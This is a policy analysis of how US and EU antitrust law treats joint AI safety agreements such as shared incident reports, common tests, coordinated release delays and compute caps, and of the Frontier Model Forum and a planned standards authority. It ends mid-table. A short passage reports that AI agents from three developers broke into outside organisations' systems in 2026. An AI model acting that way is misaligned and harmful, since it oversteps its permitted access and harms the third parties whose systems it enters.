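Every contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Under the per se rule, price fixing, bid rigging, market division and plain limits on output are illegal without any inquiry into their effects. Under the rule of reason, a court examines the agreement's effect on competition. If the plaintiff shows substantial harm to competition, the companies must show a benefit to competition. The plaintiff can still win by proving that a less restrictive arrangement would have produced the same benefit. The law firm Holland & Knight considers the choice between these rules decisive for any agreement to slow AI, because companies have almost no defence under the per se rule.

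The doctrine of ancillary restraints often determines which test applies. It goes back to *Mitchel v. Reynolds*, a 1711 English case in which a man sold his bakery and promised not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time. The promise made the bakery easier to sell, and the court upheld it. In 1898 the American judge William Howard Taft confined this reasoning to promises that support a larger legitimate transaction. Lawyers call a promise that supports no such transaction a "naked" restraint.

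If two developers test a system together and promise not to release it until the tests are finished, the promise may be ancillary to the testing, but an agreement only to wait is not ancillary because there is no joint work for it to support.

### Why good causes did not excuse the engineers and the lawyers

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a safety argument much like the one AI developers might make. The society's code of ethics barred its 69,000 members from giving clients any price information that would let them compare engineers before choosing one. If a client insisted on that information, the engineer had to withdraw. The society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to do inferior work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court held that the trial court was right to condemn the ban without deciding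 whether this was true.

The Court called the society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better and safer goods, so judges may not consider whether it is good or bad for a particular industry. The Court added that cars, drugs and aircraft parts can cause serious harm, and that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the law. It left exceptions to Congress, which had already made some, including for insurance and farm cooperatives.

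In 1990 the Supreme Court decided *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*, a case about a joint refusal to supply. About 100 lawyers in Washington regularly defended poor people for $20 an hour out of court and $30 in court. In September 1983 about 90 per cent of them stopped taking new cases until the city paid more. Within ten days officials feared that the criminal courts would collapse, and the city raised the fee to $35.

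The Court was willing to assume that the old fees were unreasonably low and that the increase gave defendants better lawyers. It still held the boycott illegal per se as a "naked restraint" on price and output, without requiring proof that the lawyers had market power. It reasoned that agreeing to supply less is a form of price fixing because scarcity raises the price.

A joint hold on AI systems is also an agreement to supply less. Developers could reply that the lawyers stopped work to earn more, whereas companies that join a hold demand nothing from customers. The reply is much weaker if prices rise during the hold or the companies profit from selling their old models for longer.

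Both decisions leave companies some freedom. An engineer could still decide on his own not to discuss prices until he understood the job, just as a developer can decide alone to delay a release. A footnote in the 1978 opinion approves marketing restraints related to a product's safety if they have no anticompetitive effect and are ancillary to protecting the public. Rivals may lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition, so developers can jointly ask Congress to impose a hold. But under the 1990 decision, they cannot jointly stop supplying customers to press for such a law.

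### Partial protection for joint safety work

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research. Courts must judge the ventures it covers under the rule of reason, and members who notify the authorities in time are liable only for actual rather than triple damages. The Act would suit a joint testing laboratory, but it generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, as a pact to slow down would. The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, similarly defends joint research that takes place before products reach the market and does not unnecessarily restrain later competition.

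Companies can also describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to sue. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, such guidance governs only the agencies' own enforcement. A court may find it persuasive in a private or state lawsuit but does not have to follow it.

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint statement that properly designed exchanges of technical data about cyber threats, such as signs of an attack, threat signatures and defensive measures, were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They distinguished this data from information about prices, output, costs and business plans. The statement is a good model for sharing warnings about flaws in AI systems, but it does not settle whether companies may coordinate release dates or the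 pace of development.

The U.S. antitrust agencies last issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000. They withdrew those guidelines in December 2024 and were working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

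### Article 101 in the European Union

A developer based in California also has to obey European competition law if its agreements affect trade in the EU. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that have as their "object or effect the prevention, restriction or distortion of competition". If the object is anticompetitive, as with price fixing or limits on output, the European Commission does not have to prove any effects. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for a breach, and the agreement is void.

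Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined 14 forms of cooperation between AI companies under these rules. A company can defend an agreement that restricts competition by proving that it meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. It contains only restrictions that are indispensable to the benefit.
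4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

Hua and Belfield count safety improvements among the benefits, which gives companies a somewhat better argument than the engineers had in the United States. The fourth condition requires competition to survive, but a hold over a flaw that all frontier systems share needs every developer to join. A hold on one dangerous capability might satisfy both requirements if the companies still competed on everything else. Hua and Belfield recommend cooperation broad enough to dampen the race but narrow enough to leave real competitors.

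Hua and Belfield also consider OpenAI's Charter promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is ahead. A truly unilateral promise is outside Article 101. But if rivals respond with similar public promises, the Commission could treat the exchange as an agreement, even if nobody carries it out. In an investigation of container shipping companies, the Commission took the preliminary view that public announcements of future price increases could breach the rules. Hua and Belfield therefore advise OpenAI not to contact competitors to persuade them to follow its example, which makes it harder for a company to get its rivals to join a conditional pledge.

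### Two cases about cleaner cars

On 10 January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over their joint work on pollution controls. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing the equipment. They had shared patents without royalties and, according to the complaint, agreed not to compete in publicising solutions and to install devices only on common dates. The industry told California that it could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from independent manufacturers in 1964, the carmakers fitted exhaust controls to their 1966 models.

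The companies settled in the autumn of 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred them from further agreements to restrain work on pollution controls and required them to license existing patents without royalties. Since there was no trial, no court decided whether the joint programme was illegal.

The case is a warning to developers who share safety research. If one of them found a fix for a flaw and agreed to keep it back until all the others were ready, it would be doing what the government accused the carmakers of. The case is less of a threat to agreements to withhold dangerous systems, because these would delay the product until the protection was ready, while the carmakers allegedly delayed the protection and kept selling polluting cars.

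On 8 July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Between 2009 and 2014 they had held technical meetings with Daimler about AdBlue, a liquid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. Although the three companies had technology that could clean the exhaust better than the law required, they assured one another that none would go beyond the legal minimum. They also agreed on the sizes of the AdBlue tanks and how much liquid the cars would use. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

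The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, so it reduced the fines by 20 per cent. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank and a shared software platform for dosing.

The case supports a common safety standard for AI developers that sets a minimum and leaves every company free to exceed it. By the same reasoning, a standard whose members promised not to exceed it would be unlawful. The case also strengthens the argument against a slowdown. Article 101 lists agreements that limit or control "technical development, or investment" among its examples of prohibited agreements, and a pact to slow AI would limit both. The developers would have to argue that they were competing over safety and holding back only something dangerous.

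### Five agreements from mildest to strictest

No court has ruled on any of these kinds of AI safety agreement, so the table gives the most likely treatment of each based on existing cases.

| Agreement | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Share incident reports | Rule of reason, low risk | Low risk if reports omit commercial plans |
| Use a common safety test, each company deciding alone | Rule of reason, low risk | Judged by its effects, low risk |
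| Require a certificate before release | Rule of reason, with a higher risk if it shuts out competitors | Judged by its effects, perhaps needing the exemption |
| Delay a release together | Per se, unless ancillary to wider cooperation | Probably anticompetitive by object, so the exemption is hard to obtain |
| Cap computing power | Probably per se | Probably anticompetitive by object, with the weakest claim to the exemption |

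Incident reports resemble the exchanges that the 2014 statement covers. The strongest argument for allowing them is that a warning leaves each company to decide what to do about its own system. The analysis on Mondaq puts model vulnerabilities and malicious uses in the same class, and the current and former officials it quotes see room for such cooperation. However, a report about an unreleased model may reveal to rivals what it can do and when it will appear, which is the strongest objection. An intermediary could remove those details before passing the report on.

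A common safety test also helps buyers compare systems from different companies. Holland & Knight expects a court to view companies that invest jointly in safety research but set their own timelines far more favorably than companies that promise to slow down collectively. An opponent would argue that the leading developers could design the test to suit their own systems, or that an agreed pass mark had become an unspoken rule about release. Members should therefore be free to release a system that fails, and to run harder tests and advertise the results.

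A required certificate removes the first of those freedoms. Its defenders can argue that it gives customers an assurance no single company could provide, and that independent certifiers, published criteria and a right of appeal prevent abuse. The strongest argument against it comes from *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). A gas industry association had refused to approve a manufacturer's burner, and utilities would not supply gas to burners without the association's seal. The manufacturer alleged that the tests were not objective and that its competitors had influenced them, and the Supreme Court let its lawsuit proceed. An AI scheme would run a similar risk if its members persuaded cloud providers to refuse uncertified systems. A scheme that bound only its members would carry less legal risk, but their promise not to sell uncertified systems would still limit supply.

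Lawyers disagree most about agreements to delay releases. Holland & Knight thinks no safety justification is likely to save an agreement that a court classifies as a naked restraint on output. According to a less categorical analysis on Mondaq, a coordinated slowdown raises greater concerns than separate decisions, but its legality would probably depend on the facts. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust specialists whether a coordinated slowdown in releases was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) reject the request for an antitrust exemption as a ruse.

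The best defence of an agreed delay is that it is ancillary to joint work on repairing a flaw. To support this defence, the companies would identify the flaw, work on the remedy together, and end the delay on a fixed date or when an outside assessor found the flaw repaired. If a court then applied the rule of reason, the strongest objection would be that the companies could have shared the evidence and decided separately whether to delay.

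The companies can answer with the payoff model, in which two fully informed companies may still both deploy. But the plaintiff can use the same result to show that, without the agreement, the companies would have competed by releasing their systems.

Evidence about profits might help the companies more. If there were no danger, each company in the model would earn 50 by competing and 40 by holding, so a hold would make sense only to companies that believed in the danger. This inference fails if a hold lets them save money or charge more for their existing AI systems, so a court would want to see their prices and costs.

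A cap on computing power is the hardest of the five to defend. Holland & Knight lists the amount of computing used for training among the things developers might coordinate, along with the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Auditors can measure computing power, and if the cap applied only to training, companies could still compete on price, service and efficient use of their chips. But a cap restricts innovation in systems that nobody has yet found dangerous. It could also protect the current leaders by preventing a follower from overtaking them by buying more computing power. Since the developers are among the largest customers for AI chips, chip makers might also claim that their customers had conspired to buy less.

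### Whether preventing a catastrophe serves competition

The most ambitious defence of the stricter agreements is that preventing a catastrophe serves competition. Lawfare argues that genuine collaboration on safety could greatly reduce catastrophic risk, but that fear of antitrust action discourages it. A lawyer could build on this by arguing that a disaster would destroy customers' trust or lead governments to shut the market down, leaving nothing to compete over. Anthropic's warning to investors about sweeping regulation gives this argument some support.

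Companies can defend a particular hold by claiming that it leaves customers with more products and more choice in the long run. They cannot defend it by claiming that competition makes AI dangerous, which would repeat the engineers' mistake. Suppose AI services are worth 100 a year to their buyers, and releasing a flawed system carries a 1 per cent chance of an accident that closes the market for ten years. The expected loss is 10. Buyers would lose about 8 if every AI service were interrupted for four weeks, and much less if only new models were held back, because they could keep using the old ones. A hold that removed the risk would therefore benefit customers, even if only their access to the product is counted.

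The companies would have to prove those numbers in court, and they disagree among themselves about the risk. The comparison becomes less favorable as the hold gets longer and vaguer. In this example, a hold that suspended services worth 20 a year would cost buyers more than it saved them if it lasted more than six months.

Courts may refuse to count most of the harm that an agreement to withhold a risky system would prevent. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), a merger case, the Supreme Court would not let benefits in one market justify damage to competition in another. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors accept benefits to wider society only if the people who receive them substantially overlap with the consumers in the affected market. Under either approach, a court could count the services that AI customers would lose after an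 accident but ignore the losses of a hospital or power company that had never bought an AI system.

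## The 2026 dispute over an antitrust waiver

A court might refuse to weigh the harm that a joint hold would prevent, so developers who wanted one had reason to ask the government for protection first. Amodei made the request in a footnote to his September essay. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes him as writing that it would help for the US government to mediate talks between laboratories "or at least enable" them. Officials would not have to take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

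### What the companies wanted

A waiver for conversations would let rivals discuss a slowdown without necessarily letting them carry one out. It is narrower than the step of Amodei's plan that the footnote belongs to, which includes limits on the rate of AI progress. By October the request had grown. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

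OpenAI's Altman, by contrast, wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation", according to Tom's Hardware, and Lehane said the company's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver. OpenAI and Anthropic could both be right about the law, because Lehane was describing talks about safety cooperation, while Amodei had said only that "some forms of coordination" were legally difficult.

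Amodei's wording also leaves open who would grant the waiver. An agency can promise not to sue, but only Congress can take away a customer's right to sue. The analysis on Mondaq illustrates this limit with a policy statement in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) interpreted the existing antitrust exemption for workers who organise. The FTC could interpret that exemption because Congress had already created it, but Congress has created nothing similar for AI developers.

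### The clause in the defence bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had started on a statutory exemption before Amodei's essay appeared. Their proposal would let AI companies share information on a few subjects: loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg, reported that the proposal had gone into the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 17 September 2026) reported that senators had secured the exemption earlier in the year, before negotiations.

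The House and the Senate still had to agree on a final text of the bill before the clause could become law. Congress had enacted no exemption when the class action described below began on 18 September, and in November antitrust specialists were still debating whether it should enact one.

The clause would have helped companies share warnings but done little to help them jointly withhold a system. A company that takes a warning seriously still has to be confident that its rival will withhold too, and it gains that confidence by learning what the rival plans to release and when. The senators' list does not include release plans. The warnings it does include already carried little legal risk, so the clause would mainly have reassured cautious lawyers.

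### The officials' replies

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded to the essay three days later at an event in Washington, saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." In business, a moat is a barrier that protects an established company from competitors. New rules would impose costs that large developers can bear more easily than small ones, and an exemption would let the large developers stop competing with one another. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that he also doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also worried that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

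Ferguson's objection is strong against a broad exemption for a slowdown, because such an exemption would suspend competition among the companies that lead the market. It is much weaker against the Banks–Schiff clause, because sharing a warning about a flaw doesn't keep anyone out of the market unless the leaders share it only among themselves.

Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, was friendlier. He suggested that existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety and cited the 2014 statement on cyber threats as a precedent. He said that anyone at a frontier laboratory who came with a concern "would get a meeting".

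Two former Biden administration officials also saw no need for an exemption, though for different reasons. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as FTC chair, argued that existing laws already dealt with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". On that view, the government can prosecute a careless company after the fact or stop it from selling, so cooperation between companies matters less. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said on a podcast that developers did not need to coordinate to deliver safe products, and that the law did not prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security".

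None of these four said that rivals could lawfully agree to slow down. Their reassurance covers warnings, joint tests and similar work, while on a joint hold officials showed only that they were willing to listen. President Trump gave no help either, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware.

### Experts chosen by the Chamber of Commerce

On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust specialists' replies to a question about competing AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The Chamber, a business lobby, picked the specialists and says they span a wide political spectrum. The two answers it offered them were that existing principles suffice and no exemption is needed, and that developers need "an exemption or guidance".

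The second option combined two very different things, and the most common reply, which welcomed guidance from the agencies but not an exemption, fitted neither option neatly. Several respondents recommended the Justice Department's business review letters. One asked for "prompt (!)" answers to requests for these letters, and another wished for more confidence in today's agencies.

Specialists objected to an exemption for different reasons. One cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another wanted regulation in advance instead, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to be safe. A third thought a standard-setting organisation could serve the same purpose under current law, but conceded that fear of liability might discourage useful cooperation.

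One specialist who responded objected to the first option. If existing principles allow as much suppression of competition as safety requires, agencies and courts must weigh safety against competition, which the Supreme Court's 1978 engineers' decision arguably forbids. The specialist preferred guidance because an agency can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. But guidance cannot overrule the Court, so on this view it could clarify the legal limits for developers but not change them.

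The Chamber concluded that virtually nobody in the group wanted Congress to write a special exemption. Because the Chamber chose the group, the result does not show what antitrust lawyers in general think. The reasons members gave are more useful than the balance of opinion, and they came from people who disagreed about much else.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California (*Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, No. 3:26-cv-10693). According to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026), they want to represent all individuals in the United States who have bought subscriptions to these services since 12 September, the day of Amodei's essay. A judge would have to approve that class before the case could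 proceed on behalf of anyone else.

The plaintiffs allege that the companies breached section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to limit how fast they improve competing products. They claim that subscribers will get slower improvements than they would have under competition, so a subscription is worth less than its price. They want triple damages, a jury trial and an injunction.

The plaintiffs' evidence consists of public statements and press reports. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings in the complaint. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies of Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Lehane's remark about several weeks of talks as the confirmation. They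 also point to the July open letter, in which employees acknowledged the pressure not to slow down alone.

The plaintiffs also cite the request for a waiver. They argue that Amodei asked for one because he knew that coordination was legally risky, and that OpenAI showed intent by going ahead without one. The same facts also support the opposite inference, because a company that asks permission to make an agreement may not have made it yet.

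The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, and they do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They call the joint plan a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". According to Arab48, the injunction would forbid joint limits on development speed, computing power, training and release dates, but would leave each company free to take its own safety measures. These prohibitions would not stop companies from exchanging incident reports.

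This distinction follows competition law closely, but it works poorly when systems share a flaw, because a company that withholds alone is still exposed to its rival's system. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told reporters that AI "could kill us all" if private, self-serving agreements controlled its safety. He may be right that the public should not leave the matter to the companies, but individual restraint protects nobody from such a danger unless every developer happens to choose it.

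No court had ruled on the allegations when Arab48 reported on them on 21 September, and the companies had not responded to CBS News the day after the filing. Their most obvious defence is that they never agreed on anything. The executives who endorsed the essay named no system, date or limit, and Musk doubted that research would slow at all. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 four days after the lawsuit began, which makes a theory of slower improvement harder to support.

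To win, the plaintiffs would have to prove that a delay resulted from an agreement and made subscriptions less valuable. The later holds do not prove this by themselves. OpenAI stopped training on 20 September after a security failure, and Amodei described Anthropic's November delay as "voluntary and unilateral". If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages, which would be far better evidence than the public statements, whichever side they helped.

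### Guidance that has not arrived

Woodward said in September that the Justice Department was considering guidance on antitrust and AI safety, and the specialists in the Chamber's survey were still asking for it two months later. On 3 December the department announced AI guidance from a task force that Woodward leads with another official. But according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), that guidance is for prosecutors judging the internal compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI. It covers monitoring, independent testing and limits on what automated systems may do, but not cooperation between competitors. The department appears not to have issued the antitrust guidance, and no developer is publicly known to have asked for a business review letter.

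The White House has meanwhile encouraged the companies to work together. At a meeting on 29 September, developers signed a voluntary accord to meet regularly and establish safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The accord's controls cover each company's own monitoring, audits and board oversight, not the pace of development. A defendant could cite the president's approval to explain why executives were meeting, but his approval does not change the Sherman Act.

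Ferguson opened an investigation of several leading developers for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company under investigation by the FTC has an extra reason to be careful about what it says to its rivals.

### A real deterrent or an excuse

Critics such as Hanley and Rao, who called the request for an exemption a ruse, suspect that antitrust law gives developers a respectable reason not to withhold risky systems. Much of the evidence is consistent with that suspicion. The law has never stopped a company from withholding its own system. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reported that both companies' leaders cited their own voluntary pauses when they asked for tighter rules in November. Miller and the officials said the law already leaves room for joint safety work, and OpenAI agreed. A developer that blamed the law for its own failure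 to share a warning or a test would have a weak case.

The law is a more serious obstacle to an agreed delay. The *Buist* plaintiffs sued within six days of an essay proposing one, before anyone had announced terms. The analysis on Mondaq warns that private litigants may try to punish developers even if the agencies do not object. An official's promise of a meeting would not protect developers from these private suits.

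Damages may worry the companies less than an injunction or criminal charges. In an invented example, ten million subscribers pay $20 a month, and slower progress makes a subscription worth 5 per cent less for a year. Each loses $12, and triple damages come to $360 million, or about 0.4 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue. A company that believed a hold would prevent a disaster could afford that. An injunction could end the hold halfway through, and executives may fear criminal charges even if prosecutors seldom bring them in such cases.

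The lawsuit may also discourage companies from talking about one another's restraint. The plaintiffs used both Anthropic's request for permission and OpenAI's decision not to wait for it, so a cautious lawyer would now advise a chief executive against making either kind of statement. Conditional pledges require such statements because they must name the rivals whose restraint would trigger them. This may partly explain why Amodei emphasized unilateral steps in November, though he had other reasons to stress that Anthropic was acting first.

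Antitrust law therefore better explains why no developer has signed a joint hold than why none has withheld a system alone for longer. It is harder to tell whether the companies would sign if the law allowed it, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would lose little by requesting an exemption it expected Washington to refuse.

To show it was serious, a developer could draft a narrow agreement that named a specific flaw, an outside assessor and an end date, and submit it to the Justice Department for review. A favourable letter would not bind the *Buist* plaintiffs, and it might come too late to address the danger. But the draft would commit the company in writing to terms its rivals could accept, which no developer has yet done in requesting a waiver.

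## The Frontier Model Forum and the plan for a standards authority

A joint hold needs an organisation that can appoint an outside assessor, maintain the rules and deal with a company that breaks them. The developers already share one such organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, and in September 2026 three of them were planning another. That month, the White House also obtained safety promises from six companies. None of these arrangements is publicly known to include the power to stop a company from deploying a system.

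### The Forum's members and money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to advance safety research, identify good practice, share knowledge with governments and others, and support uses of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change. Amazon and Meta have since joined, but xAI and the Chinese developers have not. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members fund the organisation through fees and their representatives sit on its board.

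The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) gives the organisation's operating revenue as $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. It does not state how many people the Forum employs. Assuming each employee costs $250,000 a year, $3 million would pay for 12 people and nothing else. METR raised more than 20 times as much in commitments in six months of 2026. Judging by their job titles, most of the Forum's six directors work on policy or public affairs, so they probably cannot commit their companies to delaying a product.

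To join the Forum, a company must be able to build a general-purpose model better than any that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. This is a generous test, and the Chinese developers of the best open-weight models would probably pass it. They are not members, perhaps because the Forum also requires a track record of safety or because they are not interested in joining.

The Forum comes closest to addressing withholding in its safety requirement. As of September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* required applicants to show that their own safety reviews could lead to "the delay or suspension of model deployment". A company that had such a process but never used it would still qualify. The admission criteria do not cover what happens if a member later weakens its policy. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers identified four developers that had weakened or dropped their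 commitments to pause, and all four are Forum members.

### Guidance, grants and shared warnings

The Forum publishes guidance on assessing dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds and using outside assessors. In May 2025 it described an emerging consensus among developers on a biosafety threshold, the point at which a model's biological abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Developers would need a shared threshold like this to hold back models jointly, but this one does not require any of them to do so.

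The Frontier Model Forum runs the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that the four founders and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. The nonprofit SecureBio used a grant to build a test of 322 questions on practical problems in virus research, which any developer's safety team can run. With tests like this, developers that agreed to withhold risky systems could judge one another's models by the same measure.

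The Forum's most direct link between rivals is a voluntary agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. In the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it restricted the exchange to members and to three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other ways to defeat a model's safeguards.
- Threats, such as people trying to steal or manipulate a model, and their methods.
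- Capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons, hacking and the ability to act autonomously.

Misalignment does not fit easily into this list. The examples of vulnerabilities and threats all involve an outsider attacking a model, but OpenAI's agents attacked an outsider without anyone encouraging them to. A member could report such behaviour as an autonomous capability or a weakness in "intended functionality", but only by interpreting the agreement broadly.

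The agreement also limits what recipients may do with a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including safety tests, safeguards, research and internal safety policies. Delaying a release is not among them. A member could still use a rival's warning to design a test, run it on its own model and delay the release because of the result. The company would then be acting on its own evidence, which also reduces the antitrust risk.

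The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes its information-sharing from incident reporting, in which a company must notify an authority when a defined event occurs. Coordinated pausing requires combining the two, because a developer whose model failed a test would have to notify its rivals. The Forum has no such procedure. It also warned that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to legal duties. A duty to pause would be heavier than a duty to report, so adding one to the existing channel could discourage companies from sharing the warnings they now send through it.

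The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum says the exchange has concretely improved members' security but has given no figures that outsiders could check. It planned to try sharing with other frontier developers next.

### The Forum during the incidents of 2026

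Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, when the three companies were parties to the agreement. Press coverage of the break-ins and the pauses appears not to mention any action by the Forum. Members exchange information confidentially, so they may have warned one another without public knowledge.

The known sequence of events suggests that the companies shared little in advance. Anthropic found its own break-ins only after OpenAI's public disclosure in July. If Google knew about Gemini's attacks when they happened in May, a confidential warning could have started Anthropic's search two months earlier. In the same month, the Forum was recommending voluntary channels for near misses and early warning signs, which companies might not have to report formally. But companies can share only the warnings they recognise, and OpenAI had missed or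 failed to act on its own early signs.

Legal doubt may also have held members back. In June, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, asked Congress for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). OpenAI's view in September that safety cooperation needed no waiver was more confident than the Forum's had been in June. Meserole also told Congress that the Forum does not lobby, so it cannot ask for a law imposing a hold on all developers, though joint lobbying is one of the legally safest ways for rivals to cooperate.

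The Forum's published descriptions of its work don't mention any power to make binding rules, inspect members, punish them or tell them to withhold a system. If developers agreed to withhold systems jointly, the Forum could provide an office and a legal framework for exchanging evidence. But a board of competitors would have to act against one of its own members to discipline it, and that company could leave the Forum.

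### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning

The companies have confirmed only the outline of the new body. OpenAI has confirmed its talks with Anthropic and Google. The talks grew out of Hassabis's July proposal. He modelled his proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, The Straits Times reported. Nearly everything else comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for a report published on 24 September.

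The most detailed account of that report is 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The working title was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, and its planned functions were to:

- support outside testing of models before deployment
- set standards for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify how developers should carry out the safety commitments they have already made
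- accredit independent auditors.

Under the plan, the authority would accredit auditors, not models, so it could not block a release by withholding a certificate. Developers would not need its approval before releasing a model. The companies had not set out the authority's enforcement powers, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

The authority's work on existing commitments could still make conditional pledges more credible. Anthropic, for example, has made promises that depend on what its rivals do, and it judges for itself whether they have met the condition. If an authority defined the condition and checked each company against it, Anthropic would find it harder to avoid its promises by claiming doubt about its rivals.

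The planners had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this work, and some members of the working group doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. They wanted to supplement CAISI's tests, but nobody had settled how to divide the work. An industry body could pay for more computing power and staff, but it would be testing the models of the companies that fund it, whereas CAISI does not depend on developers' fees.

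The candidates for chief executive, chair and other posts reportedly included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. The planners had reportedly not yet formally approached some of them. The two possible scientific advisers had ties to organisations that the authority would deal with. Beth Barnes runs METR, which would presumably want accreditation as an auditor, and Paul Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI.

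The authority would decide which models were capable enough to need assessment. Its planners did not expect Meta or many open-source developers to be in the first round, though their models could come under the standards later. Leaving out Meta would weaken any effort to withhold frontier systems because of a flaw they all share. Some people in the industry worried instead that the standards would become a barrier to open-source developers who had no part in writing them.

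Meta may not want to join because Zuckerberg opposes coordinating on safety standards as well as on a slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

The three companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order to create one. According to 李, who again cites unnamed sources, the order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Huang publicly opposed new regulation, and officials then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The companies were aiming to start by early 2027, but by early December they appear not to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a list of members.

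### Why brokers obey FINRA

FINRA is also a private organisation, funded largely by the firms it regulates. Congress authorised bodies of this kind in 1938, and FINRA took its present form in 2007. Its power over brokers comes mainly from federal law and from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises it.

| | FINRA | A purely private AI authority |
|---|---|---|
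| Membership | Federal law requires almost every firm that deals in securities with the public to join | Developers can stay out or resign |
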